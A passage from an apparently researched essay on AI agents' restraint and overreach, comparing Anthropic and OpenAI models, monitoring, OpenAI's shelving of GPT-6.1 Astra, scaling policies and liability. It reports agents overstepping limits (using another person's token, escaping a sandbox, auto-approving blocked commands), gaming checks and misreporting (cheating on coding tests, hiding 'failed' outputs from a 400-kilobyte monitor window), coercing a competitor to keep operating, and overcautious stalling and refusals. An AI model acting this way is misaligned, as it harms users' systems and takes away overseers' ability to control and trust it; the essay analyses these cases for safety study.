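| Opus 4.8 | Fewer than all earlier Claude models | Less frequent |

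Anthropic updated the test for Mythos Preview, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, but it compared the older models with Mythos Preview on the updated version. A third-party summary titled *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the rates under a neutral prompt as 24% for Opus 4.6 and 13.3% for Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.6 worried Anthropic because, unlike earlier models, it kept using workarounds despite system prompt instructions not to. When it was asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. It also got around broken web pages by running code, although it had been instructed to use only the graphical interface. But it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take blatantly improper shortcuts that Anthropic had planted, such as credentials to get past a login page.

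Anthropic's staff saw the same tendency in their own work. When Opus 4.6 could not log in to GitHub, it found and used an access token that it knew belonged to someone else. To use a feature of an internal tool, it turned on a setting whose name warned that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. When it thought one program it had started was broken, it shut down all of the user's programs on that system.

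Sonnet 4.6, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.6, used workarounds more often by default. Anthropic could easily reduce this with a system prompt, though prompting was much less effective on Opus 4.6. A customer who knew to add the instruction could therefore get more restraint from Sonnet 4.6 than its default behaviour suggests.

Restraint on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another. In a separate test of more than a hundred realistic coding situations, Opus 4.6 avoided destructive actions better than Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher still. But both 4.6 models overstepped more than their predecessors when they worked through a graphical interface.

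Like Zhong and colleagues, Anthropic gives models coding tasks that they can't solve honestly. The table shows how often models cheated with minimal instructions and with a prompt that told them to report unreasonable tasks and not to write code just for the tests.

| Model | Minimal instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
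| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |

The prompt reduced cheating in every model, but each still cheated on at least a fifth of the tasks. The results also seem to depend on the set-up. In the later comparison with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had a cheating rate of 37.5% with the prompt, according to the third-party summary, compared with 23% in the table. Anthropic ran that comparison with tools similar to those in Claude Code, which may account for the difference, though some of it could be chance.

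### Fewer destructive actions, with worse consequences

According to the same summary, the rate of "destructive production actions", which presumably means damage to systems in live use, fell from 8.2% with Opus 4.6 to 0.8% with Mythos Preview. These exact figures come from the summary, but Anthropic itself also reports a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions for Mythos Preview. It adds that when such actions did occur, the consequences tended to be worse than with less capable models.

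If the reported drop is right, such actions became about ten times less common. So the expected damage per task fell unless the average incident became more than ten times as harmful. Total damage also depends on how much people use the model and what they give it access to. Anthropic saw more incidents with Mythos Preview even though it considered the model an improvement, and attributes this mainly to wider use and partly to worse behaviour in early versions.

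The behaviour is far less common in ordinary use than in tests that Anthropic designed to provoke it. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs. Most came when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. In one case, a block stopped an early version from starting another agent without permission checks. The model then started the agent with normal checks and wrote a script that automatically pressed the key to approve a command.

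Short tests can miss a model's worst behaviour. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misalignment before staff could use it as an agent. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored use. Anthropic concluded that it had not put enough pressure on the model in long agent sessions, partly because it is hard to produce convincing, very long transcripts with the software that simulates users and tools.

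The models continued to improve in May with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found took reckless and destructive actions significantly less often than the two previous Opus models, though milder cases still turned up during internal use. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in broader tests of behaviour and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. It acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively.

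### GPT-6 Astra and its authorised scope

OpenAI also reports in its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. In realistic browsing and office settings, it was also much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

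OpenAI attributes Astra's restraint to changes throughout training, from how it selects pretraining data to how it grades attempts in reinforcement learning. The restraint is therefore mainly trained, although OpenAI also monitors the model while customers use it. Astra's rate is half of Sol's, but Sol's rate was higher than GPT-5.5's, so Astra is more restrained than GPT-5.5 only if Sol's rate was less than twice GPT-5.5's.

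OpenAI's monitor could also have flagged Astra less often without a real improvement if it relied on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI used this evidence to judge whether Sol's actions in coding sessions were misaligned. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. However, OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results from browsing and office tasks are also more reassuring, to the extent that they measure actions instead of reasoning.

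### Do more capable models show less restraint?

In the results so far, restraint doesn't consistently fall as models become more capable. Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 and overstepped more often, but Astra, which was more capable still, overstepped less than Sol. Mythos Preview was both more capable and more restrained than Opus 4.6. In OpenAI's overwriting test, the largest GPT-5.6 model protected users' changes best and the smallest did worst. On Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, however, the small Haiku 4.5 cheated least when given minimal instructions, perhaps because it was less able to find a way to cheat.

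Greater ability can make an agent more or less restrained. A more capable agent is better at detecting that a command will destroy something, but it also finds more ways around obstacles. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the developer rewards. Newer models aren't automatically more restrained. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

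Anthropic reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It removed this training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved as Opus 4.7 had, but it was less successful because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic accepted the weaker performance for the time being and is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

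Instructions can bring out similar behaviour. Andon Labs put an earlier version of Mythos Preview in competition with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and told all of them that only the most profitable agents would keep operating. The Mythos version made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut the competitor off to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. Neither of the other models did anything comparable. This was a simulation with an extreme prompt, and Anthropic expects that the final version would have behaved somewhat better. But a business that tells an agent to maximise profit may well also leave out limits on how to do it.

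### Does more thinking lead to more overreach?

OpenAI suspects, but has not established, that effort partly explains Sol's behaviour. Its staff often use the highest reasoning levels, at which Sol persists more than GPT-5.5 did. Sun and colleagues provide the most direct measurement by effort level. They found that Sol read the leaked official solution far more often at xhigh effort than at low.

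That increase doesn't necessarily mean that thinking weakens restraint. At low effort, Sol may not have searched far enough to find the solution. A longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to overstep. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each obstacle. Its chance of overstepping at least once is about 0.5% in a run with 5 obstacles and about 4.9% in a run with 50, although it is no less restrained at any single obstacle. This total risk matters more than its cause to a user who only cares whether their files survive. To find out whether thinking itself weakens restraint, a researcher would have to test the model on the same obstacle at different effort levels.

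Anthropic also tested prompt injections, which are commands hidden in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will carry them out. An agent that does so is doing something its user didn't ask for. The table shows how often a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 without additional safeguards.

| Where the agent worked | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17.4% | 7.0% |
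| Graphical interface | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Web browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |

Extra thinking cut the attacks' success rate by more than half in coding but raised it by about three-quarters in the browser. The difference for the graphical interface was small and, with only 14 scenarios, could be due to chance. These results make it unlikely that extra thinking affects restraint the same way in every setting, although falling for an attack is different from overstepping on one's own initiative.

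OpenAI found that a monitor generally detects misbehaviour better when the model writes more reasoning. Sol's destructive actions were easier to spot than GPT-5.5's because Sol described planned deletions more explicitly. A developer that shortens reasoning to save money may therefore lose some of this evidence.

### What too much caution costs

An agent can also ask users too many questions. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it hesitated, stopped early and asked unnecessary follow-up questions. Anthropic also mentions that it repeatedly told users to go to bed. Opus 4.8 was the most restrained Claude model up to that point on the graphical-interface test, so the same training may have produced both the restraint and the hesitation, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

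A question is worth asking only if it prevents more loss than it causes. At the hourly wage that Sun and colleagues used, a question that takes the user a minute costs about $0.56. If an action could cause $1,000 of damage and asking first would prevent it, the question is worthwhile only if the risk of damage is above about 0.056%. A more reliable agent should therefore ask less often, so an agent that asks fewer questions hasn't necessarily become less restrained. The threshold is much higher during unattended work, because an answer may take hours to arrive.

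Developers can leave part of this choice to customers. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow a confirmation policy that the companies using the model can adjust. In tests of whether models follow such policies, Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and 0.98. OpenAI also counts needless requests for confirmation as a fault when the task is clear, and describes them as a way of avoiding the task.

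Refusals can also block legitimate work. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also get in the way of some legitimate users, who can retry the request on a less capable model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview partly refused 33.3% of legitimate requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 14.1% for an early version of Opus 4.8. However, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

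Annoying questions may make an agent less safe if users respond by switching to full access, the mode in which most of the file deletions happened. No published evidence shows that the affected users switched because of such questions. But an agent that asks only when the answer matters gives people less reason to turn off its protections.

Apparent restraint can also be a way of avoiding work. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare the published assessment of Opus 4.8 with internal discussions. The model's review mentions that Opus 4.8 had drawn attention inside the company for a pattern of stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. A customer would have trouble telling such a stop from a justified one.

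Forcing an agent to continue can backfire. In one case at Anthropic, Opus 4.8 worked under a program meant to keep it from ending a task too soon. A second model read the end of the session's record, and if it found failing tests, the program told Opus 4.8 to keep going. Opus 4.8 opened the program's code, decided that the second model was wrong, and learned that the second model could read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. Opus 4.8 then stopped writing the word "failed" and set out to produce enough output without failures to push the earlier ones outside those 400 kilobytes.

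## OpenAI's withheld models and the price of restraint

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. It also had to stop its staff from using the model for a time, because the model sometimes did things nobody had allowed. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, for a similar reason.

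### An internal model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they met a barrier in their working environment and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes went beyond the environment OpenAI had permitted it to use. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this. A model that gives up at the first barrier will pass such a test even if it would ignore the barrier by its tenth attempt if it kept trying, so a developer can mistake a lack of persistence for restraint.

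OpenAI responded partly with training. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and training the model to remember them kept its behaviour in line for longer. Better memory won't help if a model remembers a restriction and ignores it. OpenAI also took steps to make the model less likely to act without permission in pursuit of a user's goal. It doesn't describe the rewards it used or report how much each change helped.

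A monitor also now follows the whole session while the model is running, instead of judging each action separately, and it can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Needless interruptions make an unattended agent less useful, so this tuning improves the product as well as helping the staff who use it.

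OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

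In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

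The pause cost OpenAI research time but no sales, because no customer had access to the model. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra put revenue at stake.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision and gave reasons, but much of what the public knows about the model comes from the Journal's report and other outlets' summaries of it.

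| Claim about GPT-6.1 Astra | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done | Jain, on the record |
| It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations | Jain, with no evaluations named in the report |
| It was less "lazy" when a task became difficult | Jain, as other outlets relayed the interview |
| It sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported its actions | The Journal's account of the tests |
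| It tried to use external tools in unsafe ways | Press reports |

The reduction in laziness matters most here because it means the model had gained persistence while losing restraint. Jain said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the choice as one between a more persistent model and one that avoids unsafe or unauthorised actions. The trade-off can't be inevitable, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within scope. Training for persistence or restraint alone may tend to weaken the other, but developers may be able to improve both with enough work.

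Without figures, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress. The decision was a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Several accounts mention the decision together with a separate incident. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI says the research model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter network restrictions and better monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

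### What OpenAI sold instead

OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Based on the prices in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. Jain's published remarks are only about Astra, so they don't show whether Sol passed the same tests or was held to a lower standard.

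OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI gave up only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have brought in over those weeks, which is much less than the revenue of a flagship model.

The replacement also had a problem with reporting. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding, from its system card, that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. The omissions may be milder than GPT-6.1's misreporting, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault that it had rejected in September. Scores for GPT-6.1 and its replacement on the same tests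 would settle this. Infobae reports that OpenAI says it is investigating the causes.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This makes its good results on scope less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work.

### Pressure from both sides

OpenAI uses restraint to sell its models. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, it tells customers they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence" and cites the model's record of staying within scope. A successor that exceeded its scope more often would have undercut this claim within weeks, and customers might still have remembered the files GPT-5.6 deleted in the summer.

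In July, OpenAI's models had also escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity more widely and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Each of those organisations is a possible claimant or a customer whose trust OpenAI has to win back. The breach may well have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it probably did not influence the pause of the long-running model, which was back in use several weeks before 20 July.

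Employees can also push for restraint, at least by leaving. According to The State of AI, the researcher Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. After deciding to leave, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. A company that loses this reputation could find it harder to recruit researchers like Coxon. OpenAI's head of safety explained the shelving publicly, but that doesn't show whether staff had demanded it.

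But the model was commercially promising. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, it was meant to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise this ability when they publish how long their agents run unattended. News of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new flagship would have been welcome. About a month later, thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until GPT-6.2 arrived.

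Large computing bills add to the pressure to release models. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models. If a delayed release leaves chips idle, the company still has to pay for them. It can use some of that capacity for research or older models, but those may bring in less.

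Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November, after the cancellation, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock-market listing until the next year. This suggests that shelving one model did not scare investors away, but it doesn't show whether they would have paid more without the cancellation.

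The reasons Jain gave were about safety and alignment. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI also wanted to protect sales or avoid lawsuits, and that it released GPT-6.2 quickly because of Anthropic, but neither is documented.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a rule for such decisions, at least for the gravest risks. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer makes that commitment.

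The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, so it wouldn't normally determine whether Anthropic releases an agent that deletes files. It is still the clearest case of a developer stating that competition makes restraint harder.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* justifies the change as a collective action problem. Because the total risk depends on what every developer does, if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.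 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

One defence is that the old promise was weaker than it seemed. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the promise was least reliable when keeping it would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

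An example with invented numbers shows when the collective action argument works. Suppose two companies each have a risky model ready. An accident at one would also harm the other, since a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Anthropic told investors in a filing described in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company expects to lose $3 billion through accidents if both release, $1.5 billion if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Delaying costs a company $0.5 billion in postponed sales, and a company that delays alone also loses $2 billion in profit to its rival.

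| Expected result for one company | Its rival delays | Its rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It delays | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| It releases | +0.5 | −3.0 |

Each company does better by 1 if it releases, whatever its rival does. So both release and lose 3 each, although they would have lost only 0.5 each if both had delayed. A commitment to delay only if the rival does too can help, because neither company then has to fear being the only one to delay.

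The result depends on how much profit moves to the rival during a delay. If the lone delayer lost only 0.5 to its rival instead of 2, it would end up at −2.5, better than the −3.0 it would get by also releasing. With these numbers, delaying alone pays whenever less than $1 billion of profit moves. Anthropic assumes in its argument that a careful developer loses a lot by holding back, but the new Astra's delay of seven weeks or less suggests that the loss is sometimes small. A pause to solve a safety problem could last much longer and cost far more.

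### Calls to slow down together

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of new models. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman backed a slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. A coordinated slowdown would solve the problem in the example above by moving both companies from −3.0 to −0.5.

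An agreed slowdown only works if enough developers take part and can check on one another. Anthropic warns in its filing that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that stayed out of the agreement would gain customers from those that joined, and any participant could secretly continue training. A slowdown also suits a developer that is already ahead, so rivals have reason to distrust the proposal even if whoever makes it is sincere.

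thezvi doubts how much Anthropic would give up. On his reading of the filing, it will accept outside evaluators who work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan relies on using its models to build better models, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus has to sell shares, though, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

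There was little visible slowing in the months after the calls. OpenAI's training pause ended after 11 days. In November, days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. It put extra safeguards in place before the release, so the calls and incidents did have some effect.

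### Has restraint cost anyone customers?

If competition punishes restraint, restrained companies should lose business. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the American government. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic largely won in a district court in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

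Anthropic lost these customers because of its terms of use, so the case is little evidence of how buyers would respond to an agent trained to ask before deleting something. Most buyers would presumably want an agent to ask. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

thezvi considers even that growth disappointing for Anthropic, which he says struggled compared with OpenAI. Among the reasons, he mentions that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Since testers had complained that Opus 4.8 asked too many questions, this could look like evidence that customers punish restraint. But they also disliked Opus 4.7, which took reckless actions more often than Opus 4.8. The rival that impressed them was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI advertised as its most aligned model. Data retention rules for Fable and seasonal changes in demand may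 have played a part too. Quarterly revenue can't separate these causes.

The evidence fits a narrower claim, that customers punish restraint when it interferes with work they consider legitimate. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that tighter cybersecurity limits make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted tasks in that field, according to Infobae. A security firm might therefore keep the older model or try a competitor's. OpenAI also cut the price of Astra by 20% and promised, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, better results from fewer tokens, so total sales won't show how many customers left because of the limits.

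Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could make some investors value the stock less. Restraint would then make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, even if it lost no customers. For now this is a prediction, and investors who fear a costly accident might value the stock more because of Anthropic's status.

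### Liability, contracts and insurance

A company that pays for the damage its agents cause has a financial reason to train them carefully. An analyst named Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects agent failures to lead to legal claims, tighter regulation, security spending, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. He sees these failures as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems.

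Contracts determine much of this for ordinary accidents. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its fight with the government might lead customers to delay purchases or demand additional contractual protections. That concern is about Anthropic's reputation, but customers could ask for similar protection against a destructive agent. In the earlier example of the crashing program, making the provider pay just over a tenth of the damage would be enough for the provider to want the agent to stop.

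Liability works less well for very large accidents, because no company can pay for them. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million. But a company that could pay at most $130 billion, roughly the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June, would expect to pay only $13 million. If liability were its only incentive, it would spend far too little on prevention.

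Insurance normally helps with this because insurers charge more for greater risks and can require precautions before covering them. But the filing warns that any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic expects it could be sued over harm its models cause and may not be able to insure itself adequately. If insurers don't offer cover, developers can't lower their premiums by training more restrained models.

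Insurance is more realistic for damage such as an agent wiping a customer's database. An insurer could compare claims across models and charge less for those that overstep less often, as car insurers do with drivers. Developers could then show customers that restraint saves money. However, models change every few weeks, so an insurer might have little claims data on one version before the next replaces it.

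### Why the choice may be hard to reverse

Even if the incentives improved, developers might not be able to change their models' behaviour quickly. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones. It describes four ways this could happen:

- Developers train new models partly on the successful reasoning and answers of older ones. In experiments, a teacher model's intentions reached a student model even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them.
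- Inside a company, changing the rules for a model means gathering agreement again from lawyers, engineers and managers, adapting the training process, and giving up behaviour that has been through billions of interactions.
- Users get used to a model, and other companies build software that relies on how it behaves.
- Once the public knows and approves of a standard, a company that abandons it will attract attention.

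These forces can preserve persistence as well as restraint. If thousands of companies build overnight processes around an agent that never stops to ask, training it to ask more often would break those processes, and customers would complain even if the change made their files safer. If developers train the next model on successful long runs, it might also pick up the habit of getting around obstacles. But customers who had come to expect an agent to confirm every deletion would notice if a competitor's agent didn't.

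The record so far suggests developers can change narrow, easily measured behaviour fairly quickly. OpenAI improved the long-running model within weeks or months, and restraint got worse and then better between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Forethought expects this, since a company can simply create training data against a specific behaviour. It thinks broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change. It also acknowledges that habits can only form around uses that already exist.

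It advises developers to prepare alternatives before anyone needs them, for example by writing different rules for a model, building the training tasks and tests for those rules, and trying them out internally. It also asks developers to take particular care when a new kind of use appears and no default exists yet, a stage it compares to wet cement. One example is agents that deal with people other than their own users. Models still behave inconsistently in this role, and a vending-machine agent may give away too much or drive a very hard bargain.
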